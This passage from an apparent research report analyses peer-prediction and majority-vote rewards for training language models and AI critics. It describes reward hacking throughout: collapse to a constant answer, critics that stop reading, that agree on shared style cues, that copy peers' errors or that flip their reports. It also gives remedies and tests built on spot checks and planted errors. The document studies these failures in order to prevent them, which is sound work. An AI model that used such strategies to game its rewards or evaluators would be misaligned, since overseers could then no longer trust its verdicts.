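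The starting model also affects how long the rewards stay accurate. Using settings chosen to speed up the decline, He and colleagues counted the training steps until fewer than 1% of rewards matched those from an answer key. The count ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models. Models that took longer tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers.

### Why one reward produces both

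Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability c. The chance that two samples match is

c² + Σ p_b², summed over the wrong answers b.

When wrong answers are scattered, the second term is small, and raising c is the easiest way to increase agreement. With c = 0.4 and six wrong answers at 10% each, agreement is 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22. Raising c to 0.5 and splitting the rest equally among the wrong answers increases agreement to about 0.29. On questions where a wrong answer is the most common, the same reward reinforces that answer.

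On difficult questions, a model could earn much more reward by making its samples agree. If samples agree only a fifth of the time, always answering "1" would increase agreement fivefold without solving anything. But a single sample gains nothing by answering "1" while the others answer something else, so many answers have to shift together. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this shift to the model using the same weights for every question.

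In Ding's model, there are N questions with two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of answering + to question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that question alone, v is common to all questions, and λ measures how strongly v affects them. In a language model, v could be a preference for a particular number. Each uᵢ receives one Nth of the training signal, while v receives a contribution from every question. If v happens to drift towards +, a few more votes come out as +, which pushes v further. At the same time, each question is sharpening towards its own favourite, and sufficiently decided questions resist the common push. More questions slow down the sharpening without slowing the shared drift.

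The critical number of questions is approximately

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ)/(λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial random drift and G is larger when the questions start out less decided. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 62% for each question's favourite answer, the threshold was about 536 questions. The favourite was correct for 80% of questions. In collapsing runs, agreement reached 99.9% and accuracy fell to 50%. If the favourites started above about 79%, the model never collapsed, however many questions there were.

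Ding also trained a small Transformer, using only its own votes, to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version built to cancel any common push towards + or − never collapsed, and adding such a push back restored the collapse. The account fits the dependence on dataset size that He and colleagues observed, but predictions from the network's initial state were correct in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

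Some training algorithms also exaggerate weak votes. GRPO, which Zuo and colleagues used, subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a fraction f of the samples gives the majority answer, each of those samples gets a weight of

√((1 − f)/f).

This is 2.2 when f is 17% and 0.33 when f is 90%, so a sample with a barely leading answer counts more than six times as much as one with a near-unanimous answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) identifies this as a way a few wrong samples can dominate an update. Collapse does not require the division, however, since the algorithm that Shafayat and colleagues used leaves it out.

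### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known correct answers. Accuracy on this set peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the competition sets, so the model saved at that point was close to its best on all of them. Stopping early this way requires some correct answers and does not change the direction of learning.

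Shafayat and colleagues also trained on the easiest third of DAPO. Choosing problems by how often the base model gave its majority answer, which needs no answer key, worked about as well as choosing them by actual accuracy. The model did not collapse during three passes, and the results were comparable to training with correct answers on all of DAPO. The agreement rate quickly settled at around 0.9, which left little to gain from further agreement, so the updates were presumably weak. They caution that collapse could still occur with longer training.

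A third experiment replaced the changing peers with fixed ones. The original base model voted on every problem once, and those votes served as labels throughout training. This removes the incentive to answer "1" everywhere, because that answer earns a reward only where the base model voted for "1". Training was much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best reached with continually updated votes. However, labels that were wrong at the start remain wrong.

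*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that two related methods make training more stable. One separates the labelling model from the current learner, and the other compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version. Rephrasing can make the uninformative equilibrium harder to reach but does not remove it, since a model that answers "1" to every question would still give matching answers under any wording.

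Diversity terms instead pay the model for giving less common answers. Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers to majority-vote training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. In groups of G samples, preventing collapse requires a bonus coefficient above

1/ln(G − 1).

If the bonus equals a coefficient times the negative logarithm of an answer's share, a lone dissenting answer among 64 samples earns more than the others once the coefficient exceeds about 0.24. This threshold is two to three times as high if the bonus is added after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the experiment, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 samples was correct, but single samples were less accurate than without the bonus. Hwang and Hwang prove more generally that exploration which treats all answers alike preserves their order, so it can keep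 a correct minority answer available but cannot make it the majority.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* still bases the reward on the majority vote but leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update, so training reinforces the reasoning without directly making "1" more likely. This lessened the collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. *What If Consensus Lies?* proposes withholding positive rewards unless one answer has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. This avoids reinforcing weak majorities but still rewards wrong answers that meet both conditions.

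Correcting confident errors requires information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the candidate answers with an external tool before rewarding them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) obtains correct labels for selected questions. Its best strategy substantially reduced collapse, but it used the correct answers to select the questions, so the result is an upper limit on what a practical selection rule could achieve.

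### Subtracting agreement across questions

None of these experiments subtracts agreement between answers to different questions, so they are evidence about output agreement, not correlated agreement. With that subtraction, an answer a to a question would earn pₐ − qₐ on average, where qₐ is the share of answer a across all questions. A model that always answers "1" would earn nothing. A model that has settled on a separate answer to each question would still earn at least 0.97 if no answer accounts for more than 3% of all answers.

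The subtraction therefore removes the reward for universal agreement on "1", but it barely affects sharpening towards a wrong answer, because qₐ is small for right and wrong answers alike while answers are varied. If the initial majority answer to a question is wrong, the model would still tend to end up giving that answer.

Ding tested a bonus, similar to this subtraction, for keeping the pooled answers to all questions balanced. The bonus equals β times the entropy of the pooled answers, which is highest when + and − are equally common. If p is the probability of + on one question and q is the share of + across all questions, output agreement changes the log-odds for that question in proportion to p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Correlated agreement subtracts p(1 − p)(2q − 1) from this. Near q = ½, the entropy bonus has the same effect if β = ½, which is also the largest weight needed to stop the shared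 drift in Ding's theory.

In simulations of the simple model, a bonus above this threshold prevented collapse at every dataset size tested, and accuracy remained at the level that sharpening alone would produce. In the small Transformer, the bonus prevented the network from giving the same answer to every input, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network answered + about half the time, following a pattern in its inputs unrelated to the digit sums, much like reviewers who report errors according to a claim's first letter. Under correlated agreement, this rule would earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as perfectly correct answers.

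## Training AI critics on peer-prediction rewards

Developers usually train critics and judges on cases whose correct verdict they already know. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant method as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the model's verdict matches the correct label and 0 otherwise. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic assessed solutions from a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash and earned a reward when its verdict was correct. Peer prediction would replace the label with another critic's verdict, so developers could train on work that nobody can check. However, critics are a difficult case for peer-prediction rewards because they choose between only two reports and most of the claims they read contain no error.

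### A worked example with rare errors

Suppose 10% of claims contain an error, and a critic sees an error in 70% of the bad claims and 10% of the sound ones. A second critic is equally good, and the two make their mistakes independently. These figures are invented, and the results below are hand calculations from them, not experimental findings. The two critics see the following combinations.

| | Peer sees an error | Peer sees none |
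|---|---|---|
| Critic sees an error | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Critic sees none | 10.2% | 73.8% |

Each critic sees an error in 16% of claims. Under output agreement, two truthful critics match on 79.6% of claims and earn 0.796 each. A critic that always reports "no error" when paired with a truthful peer earns 0.84, so truthful reporting is not an equilibrium. When a critic sees an error, there is only a 36% chance that its peer saw one too, so it earns more by reporting "no error".

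Correlated agreement makes truthful reporting an equilibrium again, but two truthful critics receive a reward of only 0.065, about a quarter of what truthful agents received in example W2a. Feng, Yu and Chen's theorem does not guarantee convergence to truthful reporting here, because it requires both kinds of agreement to be more likely than either kind of disagreement. The critics both see an error on 5.8% of claims but disagree in each direction on 10.2%. Their signals are still positively correlated, so under the replicator equation they move away from constant reports, but going from 1% to 50% truthful takes about 1,580 units of time, compared with 419 in W2a.

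A reward penalty for effort changes the direction of learning as well as its speed. If reading a claim properly lowers a critic's reward by 0.05, for instance because the developer penalises long reasoning, two truthful critics gain only 0.015 each. By the threshold derived earlier, effort is worthwhile only if the peer is at least 77% of the way from constant to truthful reporting. A critic whose peer reports two thirds of the errors it sees, and never invents any, would therefore learn to stop reading. Shnayder and Parkes found a similarly low gain from effort in real peer assessments.

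Much of the difficulty arises because errors are rare. The next table shows this with examples in which only the share of bad claims varies and the critics' accuracy stays the same.

| Claims with an error | Output agreement, both truthful | Output agreement, always "no error" against a truthful peer | Correlated agreement, both truthful | How truthful a peer must be for effort to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
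| 5% | 0.808 | 0.870 | 0.034 | Even a fully truthful peer is not enough |
| 10% | 0.796 | 0.840 | 0.065 | 77% |
| 25% | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.135 | 37% |
| 50% | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.180 | 28% |

Once more than 22% of claims are bad, truthful reporting becomes an equilibrium of output agreement and the signals satisfy the theorem's assumption. A developer could therefore raise the share of bad claims above this threshold by selecting harder material or planting errors in sound work. But the developer would know where the planted errors are, and so could also reward critics directly for finding them. A critic trained on a set in which half the claims are bad may also flag too many claims in ordinary work.

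### Agreement on cheap cues

A critic can react to something visible at a glance, such as an undefined abbreviation or an untidy equation, without following the argument. Two critics that object to the same style faults agree almost perfectly. Because their objections vary from claim to claim, subtracting chance agreement does not remove the reward.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) models this possibility in peer grading. Each grader can make an effort to observe a high-quality signal or observe a low-quality one without effort. In the extreme case the paper analyses, the low-quality signal carries no information about quality and is identical for all graders, as the length of an essay would be. The paper considers payment rules that work without knowledge of how the signals are distributed, including correlated agreement.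 If the low-quality signal happens to follow the same distribution as the high-quality one, reporting it brings the same reward without the effort, so all graders are better off when none of them reads the essays. For every rule of this kind, there are therefore situations in which the truthful equilibrium leaves every grader worse off than an uninformative one.

The theorem does not establish how common such situations are, but critics looking for rare errors can easily be in one. If a style fault unrelated to errors occurs in 16% of claims, two critics that flag exactly those claims earn 0.269 under correlated agreement, four times the reward for honest reading. Critics that flag a fault occurring in only 3.4% of claims already earn as much as honest readers. When honest critics are mixed with critics that flag the 16% fault, honesty spreads only if more than 81% are honest at the start.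 With the 0.05 penalty for effort, the threshold is 96%.

Critics can abandon honest reading gradually. Suppose they report every error they see but also object to some of the style faults in claims where they see no error. Objecting to these faults raises a critic's reward once its peers object to about 5% of them under correlated agreement, but only once they object to 43% under output agreement. The subtraction that removes the incentive for constant reports under correlated agreement also makes critics more responsive to shared cues, because even a slight excess of agreement on a claim earns a reward.

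Language models share such cues even before being trained to agree. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) analysed 105,600 evaluations in which three frontier models judged the work of 32 others. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72. Giving judges the same rubric structure alone restored 62% of their total agreement, and they were least consistent on the best answers. The study concludes that the judges wrote sophisticated critiques but based their scores on shared surface features. It did not train the judges on agreement, so it does not show that learners would move towards these features. The closest test is Ding's small Transformer, which ended up following a pattern unrelated to the right answer when it had to keep its two reports balanced.

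### The case for spot checks

Trusted evaluations of a few claims can distinguish errors from style faults. Gao and colleagues compare two reward rules that use such evaluations. With probability p, both rules check a grader's report against that of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. Otherwise, the hybrid rule rewards the grader by peer prediction, while the simpler rule gives a constant reward.

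They prove that the simpler rule needs no more checks than the hybrid to make honest effort the most rewarding outcome. The proof requires that, without checks or effort costs, agreeing on the free signal is an equilibrium and pays everyone more than honesty. Under natural assumptions, this condition holds for every distribution-free peer prediction rule they know of. The simpler rule also gives a stronger guarantee, that honest effort is each grader's best strategy whatever the others do. It only has to make honest effort worthwhile for each grader individually, whereas the hybrid has to outweigh the reward that the whole group earns by agreeing on the free signal.

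In the rare-error example, a trusted evaluator who is always right gives an honest critic an average reward of 0.108, calculated in the same way as correlated agreement, and gives a critic that follows the style fault an average of zero. If the reward for unchecked claims is constant, honest effort is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.05/0.108, or 46%. If unchecked claims are rewarded by peer prediction, honest critics do better than cue-following ones only when p exceeds 81%. Making all rewards ten times as large while the effort cost stays the same lowers the first threshold to below 5%, but the second only to 67%, because the reward for agreeing on the cue grows too.

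The simpler rule gives a constant reward for unchecked claims, which produces no useful update when training a model, so it amounts to ordinary training on a small labelled set. Gao and colleagues cite a peer-grading system using this kind of rule that worked well over three years of a large course. The corresponding test for critics would compare training on the available labels alone with training on the same labels plus peer rewards on the unlabelled claims.

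Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They convert each reward into the share of tasks a payer would have to check to motivate effort equally well. In their simulations, 50 agents answered four-choice questions, with five agents per question, and earned payments based on score rank. At a moderate level of effort, correlated agreement was equivalent to checking slightly less than half of all tasks, and output agreement to checking more than 60%.

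The two results rest on different assumptions. Xu and colleagues let agents vary their effort continuously but assume that they truthfully report what they observe, and they examine small changes in one agent's effort when everyone else is already working. Because their agents cannot switch to a shared cue or to constant reports, the simulations support peer rewards for critics that are already honest and need a reason to read more carefully. Gao and colleagues' result applies when the whole group might find an easier way to agree, and critics trained for thousands of steps have ample opportunity to find one.

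### Critics built on the same base model

Critics that start from the same base model tend to miss the same errors and raise the same false alarms. In the extreme case where their signals are identical, the reward for two truthful critics under correlated agreement is 0.269, up from 0.065 for independent critics, although neither critic is more accurate. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. A claim has an 84% chance of containing an error if two independent critics flag it, but only a 44% chance if two identical critics do, the same as for one critic alone.

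A learning critic can also learn to copy its peer's mistakes. If the peer is frozen and has the accuracy assumed in the example, a critic that always knows the truth earns 0.108, because the peer is often wrong. A critic that perfectly predicts the peer's verdicts, including the mistaken ones, earns 0.269. Averaging the reward over five peers with independent mistakes reduces the advantage of imitation, since copying one of them earns only about 0.106. A critic that could predict all five would still earn about 0.170 by flagging every claim that any of them flags, but it would have to learn five separate sets of mistakes. Averaging helps little when the peers have the same base model, because they share many of their mistakes.

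Some experimental evidence favours using other models as peers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematical problems with three different rewards. Rewarding the model for matching its own majority answer raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for matching the consensus of other models and 5.5 for matching the correct answer. In a similar experiment, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on easier problems gained 8.5 points on MATH-500 with the consensus reward and 10.5 with the correct-answer reward. The paper attributes the difference between the two label-free rewards to systematic errors that a model reinforces when it votes with itself but that the other models don't share. However, wrong answers to mathematical problems can differ from each other, whereas two critics that are wrong about the same claim always agree.

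In the closest published experiment on a judge, the peer was an earlier copy of the same model, the least independent kind of peer. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked models whether a conversation violated a set of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's model specification. The judges were more lenient when given all the rules at once than when given each separately. For instance, one judge found that a reply about giving melatonin to a child broke a rule against regulated advice, but reported no major violations when given the same rule among the others.

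Gemma-4-31B was trained to make its verdict on a whole set of rules agree with its frozen base version's verdicts on the individual rules. The reward was the estimated probability of a match, so this was output agreement with a fixed peer. On new conversations, the share of inconsistent verdicts fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the model's verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of those on individual rules, and the model still used all three possible verdicts, "yes", "no" and "unsure". A penalty for departing from the base model discouraged it from reaching consistency by changing its verdicts on individual rules.

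This is direct evidence that a judge can learn from a fixed peer without collapsing to one verdict. It does not show that the verdicts became more accurate, because Liao and colleagues had no correct answers to compare them with. They note that training towards the more lenient verdicts would be equally valid. That would also have improved agreement, but the judge would have learned to overlook violations. *FairJudge* (2026) likewise trains a judge by rewarding verdicts that stay consistent across evaluation settings. Such a reward can remove sensitivity to irrelevant details, but it also rewards a judge for making the same mistake in every setting.

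One proposal dispenses with peers altogether. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, scores a model by running it repeatedly. Applied to a critic, the procedure records one verdict, then reruns the critic on the same claim until that verdict recurs, and also runs it on fresh claims until the verdict recurs there. If the numbers of attempts are m on the same claim and n on fresh claims, the payment is

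(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1)),

where a bracket counts as zero if it took only one attempt. If "error" recurs on the second rerun of the same claim but only on the sixth fresh claim, the payment is 2.28 − 1 = 1.28. Robertson proves that the average payment equals the mutual information between the claim and the verdict, which measures how much the verdict depends on the claim.

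That score does not need a second critic, but it can still reward reliance on easily detected cues, since a verdict can depend on any feature of the claim. In the rare-error example, the honest critic scores about 0.09 on average if its mistakes vary independently between reruns. A critic that flags a style fault found in 16% of claims scores about 0.44, because it always gives the same verdict on the same claim.

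### Noisy and transformed rewards

Most proofs about peer prediction compare average rewards, but training algorithms seldom use the raw reward. They rescale it, cap it, or keep only the best and worst of several answers, and telling the truth may no longer be the best strategy after these changes.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* examines this for people whose satisfaction is not proportional to their score, such as graders who only care about reaching the next letter grade. It proposes that when the peer is truthful, truthful reporting should give the highest chance of reaching any given cutoff, which is a stronger property than truthfulness on average. Truthful reporting then stays optimal under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. None of the existing rewards the paper examines has this property by itself without strong assumptions about the signals.

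In the rare-error example, training with the Peer Truth Serum would teach critics to flag every claim if it reinforced only the top-scoring reports. The Peer Truth Serum gives a larger reward for agreement on rarer reports, which here means 6.25 for agreeing on "error" and 1.19 for agreeing on "no error". Truthful reporting earns more on average than always reporting "error" (1.24 versus 1.00), but it receives the larger reward on only 5.8% of claims, compared with 16% for always reporting "error". Qiu and colleagues trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, which also replaces scores with ranks. Their theorem is about average scores, so it does not automatically apply to that step, although their results were favourable.

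GRPO, the algorithm Liao and colleagues used, can completely cancel the effect of correlated agreement, because it usually divides the rewards of verdicts sampled for the same claim by their standard deviation. Suppose the developer reduces noise by averaging the penalty over many other claims. If the peer reports "error", a critic then earns 0.84 for agreeing and −0.84 for disagreeing. If the peer reports "no error", it earns 0.16 for agreeing and −0.16 for disagreeing. The larger reward for agreeing on an error compensates for the rarity of such agreement. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both pairs of rewards the same size, which in effect turns correlated agreement into output agreement. A critic that sees an error expects its peer to report "no error" 64% of the time, so it learns to report "no error" too.

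Omitting the division avoids this problem, as does comparing each report with the peer's verdict on a single randomly chosen other claim. The drawback of the second method is that the reward is zero for both possible reports whenever the peer gave the same verdict on both claims. This happens in about 73% of comparisons, which then provide no learning signal for GRPO. In the remaining cases, after seeing an error, the critic is about three times as likely to earn a reward for reporting "error" as for reporting "no error". These conclusions come from the formulas, and no published experiment seems to have tested them on critics.

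GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which all samples earn the same reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) proposes measuring how often this happens as one indicator of a judge's usefulness in training. A critic with a 1% chance of flagging a claim gives the same verdict in all eight samples about 92% of the time, so it can rarely learn that flagging would have earned a higher reward.

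*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* offers a general fix for transformed rewards. It converts the score into a lottery that pays 1 with a probability proportional to how far the score lies above its minimum, and 0 otherwise. Because the lottery has only two outcomes, no transformation that preserves their order can change which strategy is best. However, the lottery adds a lot of noise. Over a batch of 100 claims, an honest critic in the example earns an average of 0.065 with a standard deviation of about 0.036. After the conversion, it wins 53.2% of lotteries and a constant critic wins 50%, and the developer needs about 240 batches to bring the standard error down to the 3.2-point difference. Splitting each batch into 50 pairs and holding a separate lottery for each reduces this to about five batches.

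Their other proposal, enforced agreement, is more sensitive for binary reports. It fixes the number of "error" reports in a batch in advance. If a critic submits too few, the program changes randomly chosen "no error" reports to "error" to make up the difference, then applies output agreement. If the fixed number is 16 in 100, a critic that always says "no error" has 16 reports changed at random and matches a truthful peer about 73% of the time, while an honest critic matches about 80% of the time. In their simulations, even a version that always enforced equal numbers of the two reports was more sensitive in most settings than the other rewards with the stronger property. In this example, that version would overwrite about 34 of an honest critic's 84 "no error" reports, so a developer who roughly knows how often honest critics flag claims should set the fixed number to match that rate.

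Sensitivity here means how much the average score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. Xu and colleagues show that, under Gaussian assumptions, it corresponds exactly to measurement integrity, the correlation between agents' scores and the actual quality of their reports. Both matter for training because a score that barely tracks quality in an ordinary-sized batch gives erratic updates, regardless of what it rewards on average. The determinant reward, for example, has the strongest theoretical guarantee of the rewards they compared, but it performed poorly in the simulations because its scores were too noisy.

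Burrell and Schoenebeck found that a reward's robustness to strategic reporting tends to conflict with its measurement integrity, which is how well it measures the quality of reports. In their experiments with simulated and real peer grading, most rewards from the literature measured quality no better than simple baselines, and those that measured it best were highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. Adding a statistical model of how graders make mistakes improved some rewards in both respects. They conjecture that rewards that balance the two well are the most likely to teach learning agents to be truthful, but they left the study of such agents for future work.

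### Implementation faults

A peer prediction reward can also fail because it scores reports against the wrong statistic. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes such a case from an experiment on using language models for economic theory. Several Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ways to discourage grade inflation, including a peer prediction scheme for honest grading. The scheme scored each grader against a statistic calculated without that grader's data, and its construction made this statistic independent of the grader's own signal. The signal therefore could not help predict the statistic, so a constant report did at least as well as an honest one. A review step in the same system found the fault and rejected the scheme. Koren warns that the mathematics in the draft is unverified, but this argument follows directly from how peer prediction works.

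Excluding an agent's own report from the comparison makes sense, because the agent could otherwise raise its reward by agreeing with itself. But the reward is faulty if the calculation also removes what the agent and its peers both observed. A critic's reward would have this fault if a program shuffled the verdicts and compared reports on different claims, or if it subtracted each claim's average verdict from the peer's report to "correct for difficulty". The reward would still vary from claim to claim and look normal on a chart.

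GRPO can cancel the penalty in correlated agreement, leaving only output agreement. In the original form of correlated agreement, the penalty for a verdict on one claim compares the critic's report on a second claim with the peer's report on a third. All the verdicts that GRPO samples for the first claim may then share the same penalty, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The penalty survives if it compares each newly sampled verdict with the peer's verdict on a different claim, as in the version that *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* describes.

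A trial calculation on recorded verdicts would expose all these faults before training. The developer treats the starting critic's verdict on each claim as its signal and calculates how strongly the algorithm would reinforce each report. In the rare-error example, a critic that has seen an error should receive, before any rescaling, an average of about 0.20 for reporting it and about −0.20 for denying it. If the algorithm favours the same report whatever the critic saw, the reward is not eliciting the signal. The calculation has to use the final weights after all rescaling, because the raw rewards look correct in both GRPO examples.

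### Choosing the starting critic and its peers

The evidence on basins of attraction suggests training critics to report honestly before introducing peer rewards. In the rare-error example with an effort penalty of 0.05, critics that properly read more than 77% of the claims and otherwise say "no error" would learn to read more, while critics that start below that threshold would learn to read less. Making the peer reward ten times as large would lower the threshold to about 8%, and leaving out the penalty for long reasoning at first would remove the threshold. These figures are inferred from the two-signal model. No published experiment appears to have trained language-model critics from starting points on both sides of such a threshold.

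Keeping the peers fixed has more experimental support. The judge that Liao and colleagues trained did not collapse, and freezing the labels made majority-vote training much more stable. With fixed honest peers, a critic earns no reward for objecting to style faults unless the peers object to them too. However, the critic also learns its peers' mistakes, so drawing the peers from several model families is safer than using copies of the critic. The jury experiment supports using several families for mathematical answers, but extending that result to critics is an inference.

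In 2015, de Alfaro and colleagues proposed a peer-grading scheme, summarised by Gao and colleagues, that suggests a way to extend critic training beyond a first set of peers. The scheme arranges graders in a tree. Trusted evaluators assess the top layer, and each lower layer earns its reward by comparison with the layer above. Honest grading is then the only equilibrium, provided the reward at the top is strong enough and all graders know their layer. A developer could similarly train one critic on verified claims, freeze it, train the next against it, and so on. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI critics. The guarantee covers graders' incentives but not their accuracy, and mistakes could accumulate as each critic learns to predict the previous one.

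The scoring rule should stay fixed as well, including the list of report pairs that general correlated agreement rewards. Robertson compares a rule chosen once on the assumption of truthful reports with one that is re-optimised for the agents' current reports. Both give the same reward when all critics are truthful. If one critic flips its reports while its peer stays truthful, the fixed rule gives it −0.065, so it has a reason to return to truthful reporting. Re-estimating the list gives it 0.065 instead, because "error" now tends to go with "no error" and the new list counts that pair as agreement.

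### Verified claims and what to track

A developer can use a few verified claims to check whether critics report truthfully or flip their reports. In the example, an honest critic flags 10% of sound claims and a flipping critic flags 90%. If the developer tests a critic on ten claims known to be sound and treats it as flipping when it flags at least five, an honest critic fails about one time in 600. The test needs labels from outside the reports because reports alone cannot reveal flipping. The small labelled set is more useful for this test than as part of the reward. If the critics fail, the developer can reverse their reports or restart training. Using the labels occasionally in the reward would have too little effect to change a group of critics that has already settled on flipping.

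The share of claims that critics flag is the easiest warning sign to measure, but it misses critics that have settled on a shared cue. Testing with planted errors catches these critics. The table shows what different critics would do in the example, assuming planted errors are as hard to notice as natural ones.

| Critic's behaviour | All claims flagged | Planted errors flagged | Sound claims flagged |
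|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 16% | 70% | 10% |
| Always "no error" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flipping | 84% | 30% | 90% |
| Flags a style fault found in 16% of claims | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Flags every claim that looks more suspicious than average | 25% | 82% | 18% |

Twenty planted errors are enough to distinguish the honest critic from the one that flags style faults. If the developer requires at least nine detections, each critic would be misclassified less than 1% of the time.

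The last row applies the threshold drift that Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) analyse in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, assuming bell-shaped distributions of suspicion for sound and for bad claims. Correlated agreement rewards a critic for flagging any claim that seems more than 10% likely to contain an error, because 10% is the average likelihood across claims. Critics trained on it would therefore find more errors but also raise nearly twice as many false alarms. A developer who tested only on planted errors would see the improvement and miss the false alarms, so verified sound claims belong in the test set too.

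The nearest tested use of such measurements is in majority-vote training, where about 174 problems with known answers were enough to tell when to stop training. For critics, the developer would have to keep adding new kinds of planted errors, because artificial mistakes may have a recognisable style. Critics that learned to spot that style would score well on the test but miss natural errors.
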